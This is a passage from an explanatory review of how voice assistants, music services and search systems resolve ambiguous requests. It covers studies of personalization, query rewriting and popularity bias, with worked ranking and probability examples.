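But both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with about half as many follow-up questions, and these questions give a misunderstood user an easy way to correct the assistant. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem with thumbs-up reactions. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so reward models trained on these reactions scored long answers higher than questions. The developers did not train their chatbot directly on these rewards and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

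### "Africa" the continent and "Africa" the song

A word's most popular meaning on a music service can differ from the one a language model learns from text. *Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes playlists from typed requests on NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service. One example is the request "Africa". In most text, the word means the continent, but in a music catalogue it is the title of a popular song by the American band Toto. A language model that relies on its training text can treat the request as unrelated to music and return the wrong items or none at all.

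"One" could cause a similar conflict. It is usually a number or a pronoun in ordinary text, but it is also the title of a famous Metallica song. The band's name gives a model a strong clue that the word "Africa" alone lacks, so it is hard to predict which meaning a model would favour.

Melo's language model first works out which entities a request refers to, then plans which search tools to use. Between these steps, it has to look up each possible entity in the service's own data to find its type, whether the catalogue contains it, and roughly how popular or active it is. The model has written instructions for using this evidence, for example by trusting a name less if it has little activity, or by flagging a short ambiguous word instead of silently choosing a meaning. Fixed rules in the planning step then catch known patterns of error, such as a misread "not" or an artist that the system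 hasn't verified, and force a revision or a broader search.

The researchers measured what each check contributed by removing them one at a time.

| Checks in use | Misidentified entities |
|---|---|
| none | 17.4% |
| catalogue lookup | 13.4% |
| lookup and instructions | 10.8% |
| lookup, instructions and planning rules | 9.6% |

The instructions lowered the rate by 2.6 points, so catalogue evidence was more useful when the model was also told how to weigh it. The effect of the last step is less certain, because at 1.2 points it is smaller than the variation between runs of the full system. Together, the checks added roughly 2.5 seconds to the typical time for understanding a request and 1.8 seconds to the typical time for planning.

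The researchers deliberately filled their set of 298 requests with difficult cases, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. They also excluded requests they considered genuinely ambiguous, where two listeners could want different things. Without the checks, most errors were empty results rather than confident choices of the wrong entity. The experiment gives good evidence that catalogue data helps a language model recognise the names of songs and artists, but little evidence about whether the data helps when a user means the less popular of two valid readings.

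The checks may sometimes work against users who want a lesser-known meaning. The catalogue lookup replaces popularity in text with popularity among the service's listeners. This helps someone who asks for "Africa" and wants the Toto song, but not someone who wants an obscure artist called Africa, because one of the instructions lowers confidence in names with little activity.

Melo's developers also found that when a request combined many conditions, the search often returned too few songs. The agent originally filled the gap with a list of popular songs. Wang and colleagues report that this lost what the user wanted often enough to be a problem, but they give no rate. Alexa's query rewriting similarly replaced a request for a particular playlist with "shuffle my songs".

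The developers replaced this fallback with a second attempt. The language model now describes why the search failed and suggests a change to the plan, up to twice per request. For "niche Icelandic post-punk", the first search found three candidates. The model suggested including the other Nordic countries and alternative rock, and the next search found 42.

In tests on the same 298 requests, the agent retried in 5.8% of sessions, and 59% of those sessions ended with enough songs. A manual check found that 77% of these successful sessions kept the core of the original request, so retrying worked properly in about 46% of the sessions that needed it. Sessions with a retry typically took 15.9 seconds longer than those without one.

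The other successful attempts found songs by leaving out part of the request. One request was for slow rock from the 1960s, sung in Mongolian by women. The first search found nothing, and the second produced a 20-track playlist with music by Tengger, a well-known Mongolian rock singer, and the Chinese rock band Tang Dynasty. The playlist kept the Mongolian-flavoured rock, but Melo had dropped the decade, language, female singers and slow tempo without telling the user.

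## Who is misread, and how much it matters

How often popularity overrides what a user meant depends on how often people who use the same words want different things. Researchers have measured this in web search, where queries are also short and often ambiguous. In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009) compared the best ranking of results for one person with the best single ranking for a group. They called the gap the potential for personalization.

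### The cost of one ranking for everyone

The researchers asked 125 Microsoft employees to rate 40 or more results for each query. Participants rated each result as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to what they personally would want, not to what a typical user would want. This produced 699 sets of ratings for 119 queries, 17 of which had ratings from at least six people.

Some people meant different things by the same query. For "cancer", one participant wanted information about treatments and another wanted the astrological sign. But people also disagreed about results when their aims sounded alike. Three participants who rated results for "Microsoft" all wrote that they wanted information about the company. Of the 40 results, 26 were relevant to at least one of them, but two or more gave the same rating to only six of those 26.

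To score a ranking, the researchers gave each result a gain *G* of 2 if it was highly relevant, 1 if it was relevant and 0 otherwise. Results further down the list count for less:

$$\text{DCG} = G_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{G_i}{\log_2 i}$$

DCG is discounted cumulative gain, and *i* is a result's position. Dividing DCG by the score of the person's ideal ranking gives a number between 0 and 1. *Personalization*, a set of lecture slides by Manning and Nayak, works through the paper's example of two people who searched for "slr digital camera". This is the best shared ranking for the pair.

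| Position | Result | Gain for user A | Gain for user B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia page on DSLR cameras | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | guide to professional cameras | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Canon's website | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | camera gallery | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | another Wikipedia page | 1 | 0 |

For user A, the shared ranking scores 1 + 1 + 0.63 + 0.43 = 3.06. A's ideal ranking puts all four relevant results first and scores 3.13, so the shared ranking achieves 0.98 of the ideal score. For user B, the ratio is 0.96. The average is 0.97, so the potential for personalization for this query is 0.03.

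The gap grows with the size of the group, because each new member may want results that the others don't. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Personalization* (2014), another set of slides, reproduces the paper's figures for the rated queries. The best shared ranking averaged 0.85 for groups of six, a gap of 0.15. The search engine's actual ranking scored only 0.58, so switching to the best shared ranking would improve results more than then tailoring that ranking to each person. An earlier, smaller study by the same researchers, *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search* (2007), found a similar pattern, with the best group ranking improving on the search engine's by 23% and the best individual rankings by 38%.

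Six colleagues at one company can't represent people in general, and the researchers expected the gap to be wider for larger groups. They could test this only indirectly, using clicks from 2.4 million searches by 1.5 million people and comparing search results with the documents on 59 employees' computers. The gap kept growing as groups increased to 23 people, but the growth began to slow.

The gap is also an upper limit, because closing it would require ranking results exactly as each person wants. When Teevan and colleagues built a system that reordered results using people's files and browsing history, the average score rose from 0.57 to 0.59.

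Other studies of web search agree that people differ, but not that tailoring results always helps. According to *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), a person's own ratings predicted which results that person would prefer about 92% of the time at best, compared with 80% for other people's ratings. The Max Planck slides also summarise a study by Mei and Church of 18 months of search logs. When only the query was known, the result a searcher chose was as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely results. Knowing the searcher's internet address as well reduced that number to between two and three. This probably overstates the benefit of knowing the address, because when a query appears only once from an address, the chosen result seems perfectly predictable.

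*To Personalize or Not to Personalize* (Teevan, Dumais and Liebling, 2008) found that everyone wants the same thing from some queries and very different things from others. *Context Models For Web Search Personalization* (2015) tested personalised rankings on 50,000 queries from the search engine Yandex. Many rankings improved, but some scored more than 0.4 lower on the same 0-to-1 scale. These losses complicate the argument in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) that personalisation helps people with minority preferences at no cost to the majority. That can be true if a system keeps the shared answer whenever personalising would make it worse, but the system tested on Yandex queries didn't always do so.

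### When there is only one answer

The gap can be much wider for a voice assistant that gives a single answer. Suppose again that 40% of the people who ask for "Hello" want Adele's song, 35% want Lionel Richie's and 25% want a third song. If a screen lists the songs in that order, the average score is 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.91. The formula does not penalise second place because log₂ 2 is 1. If the assistant plays Adele's song and offers nothing else, the average falls to 0.40 and the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.60.

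Giving a single answer increases the loss only when people differ over their first choice. In the camera example, the Wikipedia page in first place is as good as any other result for user A and the best one for user B. A voice assistant that gave only that answer would serve both of them perfectly, although they disagree about the rest of the list. The published curves don't separate disagreement over the first choice from disagreement lower down, so the gap of 0.15 can't be converted into a figure for voice assistants.

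### Music that voice commands could not reach

Sometimes a listener asks for a song in the only way possible and still doesn't get it. Springer and Cramer (2018), in *Play PRBLMS*, examined an experimental Spotify voice interface used by thousands of people. One of the researchers, a native speaker of American English, asked it for each of the 200 most popular tracks in the United States, and about 7% were hard to find.

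Nobody could test millions of tracks this way, so Springer and Cramer compared voice with Spotify's other interfaces. For each track, they divided total streams by the number of times people had found it by voice, then took the logarithm. A high value means people often play the track but rarely reach it by speaking. They flagged tracks whose value was more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and compared the flagged tracks that had English titles with the 5,000 most popular tracks overall.

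| Genre | Share of the top 5,000 tracks | Share of flagged tracks |
|---|---|---|
| hip-hop | 36% | 58% |
| country | 9% | 12% |
| pop | 32% | 18% |
| classic and modern rock | 12% | 2% |

Part of the difference could be that voice users like different music. But when the researchers had crowd workers ask for 50 flagged tracks from the top 1,000, only ten were false alarms. For the other 40, at most a third of requests that named both track and artist found the right track.

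Springer and Cramer sorted the problems into 12 types, including dialect spellings ("You Da Baddest"), numbers ("Twenty 8"), symbols, and sounds that aren't words ("OOOUUU"). To fix these, they collected recordings of people saying a title and stored the most common transcription as an alias, so that "skater boy" leads to "Sk8er Boi". They added aliases for 20 tracks, and most became much easier to find by voice within a week. A comparison group of 20 tracks showed no significant change.

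These are recognition failures, where the assistant can't match the user's words to the right item. In an override, it matches them to an item that most people would want. This difference affects the remedy. An alias can help everyone who asks for "Sk8er Boi" and harm almost nobody, but no single change can satisfy both groups of people who say "Play one by Metallica".

Both problems arise with "Two High", a Moon Taxi song that was popular at the time of the study and sounds exactly like "Too High", an older song by Stevie Wonder. A general speech recogniser tends to write "too high" because that phrase is more common in English. If most people who said the words wanted the Moon Taxi song, playing Stevie Wonder's went against the majority rather than overriding a minority. Making "too high" an alias for "Two High" would satisfy that majority but override those who wanted Stevie Wonder's song.

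British law will soon address similar failures for radio. Under the Media Act 2024, voice assistants designated by the government must reliably play a UK station's online stream when a user asks for it, according to *Designation of Radio Selection Services* (2025) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. RadioToday's *Alexa and Siri face new rules to protect UK radio* (2026) reports that the designated services are Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri, including newer versions such as Alexa+ and Gemini, and that the protections begin in April 2027. The assistants must also take reasonable steps to avoid redirecting listeners to competing services. This should help someone who asks for a small local station. The duty is less clear when the same words could name two stations, or a station and a song.

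### Listeners with less mainstream taste

Hip-hop is a mainstream taste that made up over a third of Spotify's most popular tracks. Research on music recommendations points to a different group of badly served listeners, those whose tastes are outside the mainstream. Kowald's *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes experiments with data from Last.fm, which records what people listen to. Two standard methods predicted the preferences of "beyond-mainstream" listeners less accurately than those of mainstream ones, and users with the least interest in popular music received the worst recommendations. The beyond-mainstream group had more than 2,000 people, including fans of folk, hard rock, ambient and electronic music.

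A recommender has to guess what someone would like, often without any request. A person who asks for an obscure song by its full title and artist leaves the assistant little to guess, so the Last.fm results have little bearing on such requests. They are more relevant to "play the song Go", where several artists have a song with that title and the assistant has to choose one. If it chooses by popularity, a listener who usually avoids popular artists will tend to get the wrong recording.

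Even then, people's general taste is an imperfect guide to whether they will be misread. Someone who likes only famous bands may want any Metallica song, and someone with a large collection of obscure metal may want "One". The same person can be in the majority for one phrase and the minority for another. If different people are in the minority each time, everyone has a few phrases that don't work, but if it is mostly the same people, they have a much worse assistant than everyone else. Teevan and colleagues suggested that some people may habitually want unusual things when they search the web, but left this for later work.

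An average can't distinguish these cases. *Towards Group-aware Search Success* (Wu, Mitra and Craswell, 2024) proposes a measure of search quality that requires results to satisfy every demographic group. This measure could reveal a problem shared by speakers of one dialect, for example. People who want any Metallica song are probably not a demographic group, so a company would have to compare individual users to find them.

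### From a wrong song to an action nobody can undo

The same kind of misreading can be trivial or serious, depending on what the assistant does next.

| What the assistant does | When the user is likely to notice | What remains after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| plays the wrong song | within seconds | little but the lost time |
| calls the wrong person | when someone answers | a call on another person's phone |
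| buys the wrong product | in the cart, or on delivery | a return, or an unwanted purchase |
| sends, deletes or pays for something | perhaps much later | sometimes the whole effect |

Popularity across all users plays a limited role in calls, because which "Sam" a person means depends on their own contacts. But a model trained on all users' requests could still choose the wrong type of entity. If most people who say "call Rosie's" want a restaurant with that name, for example, it might call the restaurant when one user wants a friend's house. A mistaken call is worse than a wrong song because it involves someone else and can't be undone by hanging up.

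With shopping, the harm depends on when the customer notices the mistake. If an assistant adds a best-selling ordinary milk to the cart of a household that always drinks lactose-free, someone can remove it in a moment. After delivery, the household may have to return it, or someone may drink it without reading the carton and get an upset stomach. If stopping a wrong song takes ten seconds and returning a product takes 20 minutes, one return takes as long as stopping 120 wrong songs.

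A misreading can do more damage when the agent can act on a user's accounts. Suppose someone says "clear my Friday" and means to move the meetings to another day, while most people who say this want to cancel them. An agent that follows the majority sends cancellations to a dozen colleagues. The user can apologise and send new invitations, but can't unsend the first messages, and some colleagues may have filled the time.

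Higher stakes also weaken the case for the majority reading, because choosing it minimizes the number of errors but not necessarily the harm they do. Suppose 80% of the people who tell an agent to "get rid of these files" want them permanently deleted, and 20% want them archived. If wrongly archiving a file does 1 unit of harm and wrongly deleting one does 100, then deleting has an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and archiving has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The agent should therefore archive the files, even though most users want them deleted.

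### Errors that leave no trace

Companies usually use their logs to find errors, but logged behaviour understates how much people disagree. Teevan and colleagues found less potential for personalization when they measured it with clicks than with ratings, including for "Microsoft", "cancer" and "gates", the three queries for which they had both kinds of data. They attributed this mainly to people's habit of clicking on whatever is near the top. Two people who want different things may click on the same first result and so appear to agree.

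In the same way, the listeners who put up with "One" don't show up in logs, and more harmful errors aren't always easier to detect. A customer looks satisfied if they keep the wrong milk because returning it is too much trouble, and an agent's log may show a task as completed until someone discovers that files are missing.

Outside judges can't fully replace the missing evidence. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared chatbot responses that took account of a user's profile with responses that did not. Evaluators who couldn't see the profile preferred the unpersonalised response in 62.5% of comparisons. When they could see it, the figure fell to 54.8%, so some of their preference came from not knowing who had asked.

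Neither the Apple paper nor the Alexa studies report how often assistants override what users meant, and neither Apple's annotator grades nor Amazon's defect rate measures this. To calculate it, a company would need to know what share of requests are ambiguous, how often the user means a less common reading, and how often the assistant then acts on the majority reading anyway. If 5% of requests were ambiguous, users meant a less common reading in a fifth of those, and the assistant always followed the majority, it would override 1% of requests. The 5% and the one-fifth are invented, and finding the real figures would probably require asking a random sample of users what they had meant.

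Springer and Cramer's comparison might offer an easier first check. They looked for tracks that people play often but rarely reach by voice. A song that the assistant often plays when people asked for something else should show the opposite pattern, with far more plays by voice than its popularity on screens would predict. If "One" made up 10% of Metallica plays started by hand and 50% of those started by voice, that would be a reason to look more closely. It would not prove that the assistant was overriding anyone, because people may ask for famous songs more often when they have to remember the title.

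## Choosing a reading from the user's own history

When the assistant has no data on a user, the majority reading is its best guess. As it gathers data on that user's choices, it can move away from the majority's preference if those choices differ from it. In a 2019 footnote, Muralidharan and colleagues suggested using individual behaviour, but they did not work out a method.

### How many choices outweigh the majority

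Suppose again that 80% of the people who say "Play one by Metallica" mean the song "One" and 20% mean any song. The assistant can treat this split as a handful of earlier requests from the same user. If it uses 10 imaginary requests, every new user starts with eight for "One" and two for any song. Each time the user makes a clear choice, the assistant adds a real request to the matching count.

Let *w* be the number of observations the split is worth, and *p* the share of people who mean the song. If the user has clearly chosen the song *s* times and any song *a* times, the estimated probability that they mean the song next time is

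$$\frac{wp + s}{w + s + a}$$

The assistant should switch to the any-song reading when this falls below one half, which happens when

$$a - s > w(2p - 1)$$

With a weight of 10, the right-hand side is 6, so a user who never chooses the song needs seven clear any-song choices, because six would produce a tie of eight votes each. Three choices are enough with a weight of 4, since the right-hand side is then 2.4.

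| Clear any-song choices so far | Probability of the song, weight 10 | Probability of the song, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 62% | 46% |
| 6 | 50% | 32% |
| 7 | 47% | 29% |

A low weight lets the assistant adapt quickly, but a few unusual requests can then make it choose the wrong reading. If a listener means the song in 80% of their requests, the assistant should always play it. With a weight of 10, the chance that it will ever switch to the any-song reading is about 1 in 16,000. With a weight of 4, the chance is 1 in 64, and with a weight of 1 it is 1 in 4. But with a high weight, a listener who always wants any song and asks once a month would have to correct the assistant for seven months.

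The best weight to give popularity depends on how much users differ. If each user always means the same thing by a request, one clear choice is enough to predict the rest, and the weight should be close to zero. The weight should be very large if every user means the song four times out of five, because a user's past choices then don't help predict the next one.

A company could estimate the weight from its logs by finding users whose first clear choice was a song and checking how often they made the same choice next time. If users don't differ at all, the rate should be 20%. The expected rate is 27% with a weight of 10, 36% with a weight of 4, and 100% with a weight of zero.

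Switching at one half also assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If playing "One" for someone who wanted any song is only a tenth as bad as the opposite mistake, the assistant should wait for 32 any-song choices before switching, even with a weight of 4. That would be absurd for a listener who has stopped the song 31 times, because each correction is evidence of how much the mistake bothers them as well as of what they meant.

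### Why accepting "One" proves little

A user clearly chooses a reading by stopping "One" and picking another Metallica song, or by telling the assistant that any song will do. Letting "One" play is much weaker evidence that the user meant that song, because people who wanted any song often let it play too.

Suppose that people who wanted "One" let it play 95% of the time and people who wanted any song let it play 70% of the time. People who wanted "One" are then only 1.36 times as likely to let it play, but people who wanted any song are six times as likely to stop it.

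Suppose a listener always wants any song, not "One" in particular, and in ten requests lets "One" play seven times and stops it three times. If the assistant counts every accepted play as a full vote for "One", it records seven votes for the song and three against. However long this pattern continues, its estimate that the listener means "One" will settle near 70%, and it will keep playing the song.

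The same ten requests support the opposite conclusion if the assistant weighs each one by how informative it is. Assume that each user always means the same thing, so the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of the song. Seven accepted plays multiply the odds by 1.36 each, and three stopped plays divide them by six each. The result is odds of about 6 to 1 that this listener wants any song. (The 95% and 70% are invented.)

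*Time and Space* (2026), which describes a store of personal facts for AI agents, recommends similar caution about names. Someone may call both their mother and their mother-in-law "mom". A bank transfer with the memo "mom living expenses" makes it more likely that the recipient is one of them, but doesn't show which. The system therefore keeps both candidates until it finds a second source or the user confirms who it was. If it chose too early, a wrong link would look exactly like a correct one in its records. An assistant risks the same mistake if it stores an accepted "One" as proof of what the user means by "one".

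### Requests that worked before

Ponnusamy and colleagues' shared rewrites for Alexa gave every user the same correction. Some of the same researchers also tried drawing corrections from each user's own past requests. *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (Roshan-Ghias, Mathialagan et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who says "laundry room on", which Alexa transcribes as "launch room on". The user has never made a successful request about a launch room, so Alexa can propose "laundry room on" instead. Alexa interprets both versions in parallel, and a later component chooses between them.

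The team studied requests to smart-home devices because every household has its own set. For each user, they collected four weeks of successful requests. From the following week, they took pairs of requests in which the first produced an error and the second succeeded. The task was to predict the second request from the first.

One model scored how well each request in the user's history matched what Alexa had heard, and returned the best match. The other, a pointer network, rewrote the request word by word, copying from both the history and what Alexa had heard. If someone has only said "turn on bedroom" before and now wants it off, the first model may return the opposite command. The pointer network can copy "turn off" from the new request and "bedroom" from the history. It chose the wrong action about a fifth as often as the first model.

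| Model | Uses the user's history | Area under precision-recall curve | Correct rewrites found at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointer network | no | 0.225 | none (never reached 90%) |
| best match | yes | 0.848 | 36.6% |
| pointer network | yes | 0.856 | 42.0% |

The pointer network needed the user's history to determine whether the user meant the bathroom or the bedroom. That history showed that the user had only ever switched the bedroom on and off.

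The test was favourable to the history, though, because the researchers treated a request as one to rewrite only if the user's second attempt matched something in their history. The result shows that a model can find the right item when the history contains it, but not how often the history does.

The method also can't learn from most overrides, because each training pair began with an error, and Alexa reports no error when it plays "One" for someone who wanted any Metallica song. The researchers counted a request as successful if Alexa carried it out and the user made no further request of that kind for a set time. If Alexa switches on the wrong light and the user then uses the wall switch, the history records the mistake as a success, which may make Alexa more likely to repeat it.

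### What a customer's purchases reveal

A user's history can help even when it doesn't contain the thing they want. Lin and colleagues tested this with shopping requests such as "add milk to my cart". They took a search system that ranks products the same way for every customer and reordered its results using each customer's past purchases. Putting previously purchased products first improved the accuracy of the top result by 8.5% relative to the shared ranking, and their full system improved it by 24.6%.

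The full system uses a graph that connects customers to the products they have bought, and products to their brands, scents, flavours and ingredients. Two customers who have never bought the same thing may still be connected, for example through two products with the same flavour. The product data covered more than 24 million items.

A neural network turns each customer and product into a list of numbers. It starts with a list for each point in the graph and updates it twice using the lists of neighbouring points. After the first update, a customer's list reflects the products they bought. After the second, it also reflects the attributes of those products and the other people who bought them. When the customer makes a request, the system gives more weight to relevant purchases, so if they ask for a bookshelf, it relies mainly on the furniture they have bought.

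One customer who searched for sun-dried tomatoes had previously bought organic aloe vera gel and organic coffee. The system moved an organic brand of tomatoes from third place to first, and the customer bought it. The "previously purchased" rule could not have moved that brand up for someone who had never bought it.

The system still needed the shared ranking. Without it, the system was 20.4% less accurate than the shared ranking alone, and without the personal information it was 18.0% less accurate. A person's purchases can show that they like organic food, but don't help much in identifying which of a million products is a jar of tomatoes.

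Many of the remaining errors were minor, such as the right almonds in the wrong packet size. Others came from relying too much on past purchases. The system recommended a moisturising shave gel to someone who had bought a moisturising body wash, but the customer chose a gel for sensitive skin. Customers also sometimes wanted to try a new toothpaste instead of buying the same one again.

### A short list for each user

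For voice requests in general, Amazon researchers Uma Naresh, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tried limiting the search to things the user had asked for before. *PENTATRON* describes a personal index for each user, a searchable list of the songs, artists, devices and other entities that the person had often used in the past 30 days. A neural network turns the request into a list of numbers and compares it with the numbers for each entity in the index.

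The system acts only if the best match scores above one threshold and the second-best scores below another. This prevents it from guessing between two similar candidates. For example, if a user regularly plays both Adele's "Hello" and Lionel Richie's, the two may match "play Hello" equally well. The personal index then makes no choice, and the decision goes back to the parts of the assistant shared by all users.

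The researchers tested the system on failed requests that an earlier rewriting system had been unable to fix. With the personal index, it found the exact entity 5.3 times as often as a search of everyone's entities. It did so six times as often when it also took account of earlier requests in the conversation and learned to group requests by domain. (The paper gives these as gains of 432% and 501%, without the underlying rates. If the shared search had found 5% of the entities, they would correspond to about 27% and 30%.)

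In one example, Alexa heard "turn ben's light on pink". The search of everyone's entities chose "brecken's light". The search of the personal index, which was limited to the user's own devices, chose "britney's light". When that search could also use the earlier conversation, it chose the right device, "benny's light", which the user had just mentioned.

The researchers also used the system to prepare a fixed table of rewrites. When they tested the table on live users, an automatic measure of user experience improved by 47.5%.

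The main weakness of a personal index is that it can only find what it contains. In the researchers' data, it contained just 20% of the entities users wanted. Uma Naresh and colleagues suggest also searching the entities of similar users. *Graph Meets LLM*, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, likewise draws on other users' requests to cover things a person has not asked for before.

### One person's taste and the whole catalogue

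Amazon researchers later personalised the search without restricting it. *Personalized Dense Retrieval on Global Index for Voice-enabled Conversational Systems* (Belyi, Dzialo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that searches the same catalogue of 1.5 million music entities for every user, but adjusts the request according to what that user has been playing.

One example is a user who asks for "Dancing Queen" by Abba, then "I Will Survive" by Gloria Gaynor, then just "bad girls". Donna Summer and M.I.A. both have songs called "Bad Girls", and M.I.A.'s is more recent and more popular. The earlier requests suggest that this user wants 1970s disco, and so Donna Summer's song. But a personal index can't find that song if the user has never played it.

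The system first has to learn which songs are alike. The researchers collected 31 million listening sessions from one month, keeping only songs that had played for at least 30 seconds. They trained a model to give each song a list of 200 numbers, with similar lists for songs that often occur in the same session. The method comes from language processing, where words that occur together get similar numbers. The songs with lists closest to that of "Baby Shark" were other children's songs, including "The Alphabet Song".

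To describe a user, the system averages the numbers for up to 50 songs that the person played in the past two weeks. This average is the user embedding. A language model separately turns the words of the request into numbers, and the system adds the two together:

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.2\,h, \qquad h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Here *r* stands for the request, *h* for the user's history and *eᵢ* for the *i*th song in that history. The system learned the weights 0.8 and 0.2 during training. It passes *v* through two more layers of the network, then finds the catalogue entry whose numbers are most similar to the result.

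A simplified version shows why these weights make sense. Suppose each song gets one score for how well it matches the words and another for how well it matches the user's taste, and the system combines the scores in the same proportions.

| Request | Song by | Match with words | Match with taste | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "play bad girls" | Donna Summer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| "play bad girls" | M.I.A. | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
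| "play bad girls by M.I.A." | Donna Summer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| "play bad girls by M.I.A." | M.I.A. | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.86 |

If a request fits two songs equally well, the assistant chooses the one that better matches the user's taste. But if the user names the artist, the assistant plays that artist's song, even if the other song is disco and the user strongly prefers disco.

The researchers also show what the system returned when three users with different histories said "play go".

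| Recently played | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Tiësto, Trinix, Martin Garrix | "Go" by Cat Burns | "Go!" by Lil Yachty |
| Olivia Rodrigo, Juice WRLD, Kendrick Lamar | "Go" by The Kid Laroi | "Goat" by Lil Tjay |
| Fetty Wap, Kodak Black | "Goat" by Eric Bellinger | "Go" by Cat Burns |

Belyi and colleagues count the last case as a success, because the system recovered from Alexa mishearing "goat" as "go". But another Fetty Wap fan who wanted a song called "Go" might also get "Goat".

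The researchers trained the system on 2.5 million requests from one week that users had repeated or rephrased, treating the song each user eventually got as the correct answer. On later requests of the same kind, the system ranked the right song first 91% more often than a personal index did. The researchers had built that index from up to a month of each user's requests, following the method of Fan and colleagues. The system also ranked the right song first 110% more often than an unpersonalised search of the whole catalogue.

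The two gains imply that the personal index put the right song first only about 10% more often than the unpersonalised search. The unpersonalised search was much better at placing the song somewhere in the top ten. A personal index tends either to rank the song first or not to contain it.

In 25.71% of the test requests, the song the user wanted was already in their recent history. The system ranked the right song first 41% more often in these cases than in the others. For example, a 50% success rate for songs outside the history would mean a rate of about 71% for songs in it. Songs outside the history still made up about two-thirds of the system's successes because users requested them much more often.

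Searching 1.5 million entries for every request took 239 milliseconds on average, which was too slow. An approximate search took 6 milliseconds but reduced the gain over the personal index from 91% to 79%. Replacing the language model with a smaller one reduced the gain to 71%. The model also lost accuracy quickly. It ranked the right song first 7% less often about three weeks after training and 17% less often after 11 weeks, partly because it had no numbers for new releases.

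This method is well suited to "bad girls" or "Hello", where the user wants a particular song and the assistant has to work out which. It is less suited to "Play one by Metallica". Two devoted Metallica fans may have almost the same user embedding, even if one means the song "One" and the other means any song by the band. Their listening history shows that they like Metallica, but not how they use the word "one". In addition, the correct answer in the training data was always a particular song, so the system never learned to recognise a request for any song by an artist.

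To interpret "one", the assistant needs to know what this user did after saying these words, as in the example with imaginary votes. This evidence is more precise than general taste but slower to collect, because the user has to repeat the phrase. The method of Belyi and colleagues can help the first time a user says a title.

### When there is no history

If a user has played nothing in the past two weeks, Belyi and colleagues build the user embedding from the 50 most popular tracks in the catalogue, so the system treats that person as someone who has just been listening to the hits. This happened in 22.47% of the test requests. It affects new customers, people who have been on holiday, and people who use the assistant only occasionally.

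Popularity has a smaller role here than in an assistant that always picks the most popular match. The 50 tracks affect only the part of the calculation weighted 0.2, where they favour songs that resemble current hits. If a user without a history says "play bad girls", this would presumably favour M.I.A. over Donna Summer. The assistant is therefore likely to misread a new user who likes disco until it has recorded some of their listening.

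The researchers grouped their results by the number of songs in the user's recent history. Each group's success percentage is relative to the average for all requests where the song the user wanted was not in that history.

| Songs in recent history | Success when the wanted song was not among them | Success when it was |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.9% higher | not applicable |
| 1–10 | 2.7% lower | 49.4% higher |
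| 10–20 | 1.6% lower | 38.1% higher |
| 20–30 | 4.6% higher | 39.2% higher |
| more than 30 | 16.7% higher | 40.0% higher |

When people asked for something they had not played recently, the system did slightly worse with a short history than with none. This may be because an average of three or four songs describes someone's taste poorly, or because people without a history ask for more popular songs, which are easier to guess. A history of more than 30 songs helped noticeably, but few requests came from people who had one.

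The other studies provide little evidence about new users, whose personal indexes start out empty. Lin and colleagues tested their shopping system only on customers who had bought something before, so the 24.6% gain does not apply to a first purchase.

Even someone who has used Alexa for years has never said most phrases to it, and may say "play Go" for the first time tomorrow. An assistant can make a better first guess by starting from the choices of similar people instead of everyone's. Suppose listeners who play a lot of Metallica are evenly split between the two readings of "one". With a weight of 4, a new fan would then need only one clear any-song choice, instead of the three required by the 80/20 split. But this still relies on a majority, and someone who shares a group's tastes may use a phrase differently from the rest of the group.

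Evidence can also carry over between related objects instead of related people. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, note that earlier methods can resolve ambiguity about objects a user has already mentioned, but don't apply what they learn to other objects. Their agent represents objects by their parts and categories, so a preference about one can inform its guess about another, and it asks the user only when it needs to.

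### What newer assistants remember

Amazon now advertises this kind of memory. According to its *Conversations with Alexa+*, a user who gets the wrong "Hello" has to correct Alexa only once, and Alexa will then remember whether they meant Adele's song or Lionel Richie's. In terms of the earlier example, an assistant that abandons an 80/20 split after one correction gives that split a weight of less than 1.7. This is sensible for song titles, since most people who ask for "Hello" probably want the same recording each time, but it still depends on the user making the correction.

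Amazon says that if users set up voice ID, Alexa+ can also recognise who is speaking and choose music to suit that person's preferences instead of what the household has been playing. Without voice ID, Alexa may interpret a teenager's request based on a parent's jazz collection. Alexa resolves some ambiguities using what the user has told it directly. Amazon says that if a British user has named their favourite football team, they can ask when "the next game" is and Alexa will identify the team they mean.

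PYMNTS's *Amazon Fuses Alexa+ and Rufus Into Personalized AI Shopping Assistant* describes a similar development in shopping, a service that remembers a customer's preferences and past purchases and can reorder items. Lin and colleagues used these kinds of information for their ranking, but Amazon's descriptions of its products don't include accuracy figures that would allow a comparison.

Developers can also include the user's history as text in a language model's prompt and let the model determine how much of it to use. In *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026), the prompt for audio search contains the user's query, their country and codes for the artists, podcast episodes and audiobooks they like most. The model outputs the code of one item. The history has no fixed weight like the 0.2 in the Alexa system, so the model is more flexible,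 but it is harder to tell why it chose a particular item. If the user has no history, the prompt contains only the query and the country.

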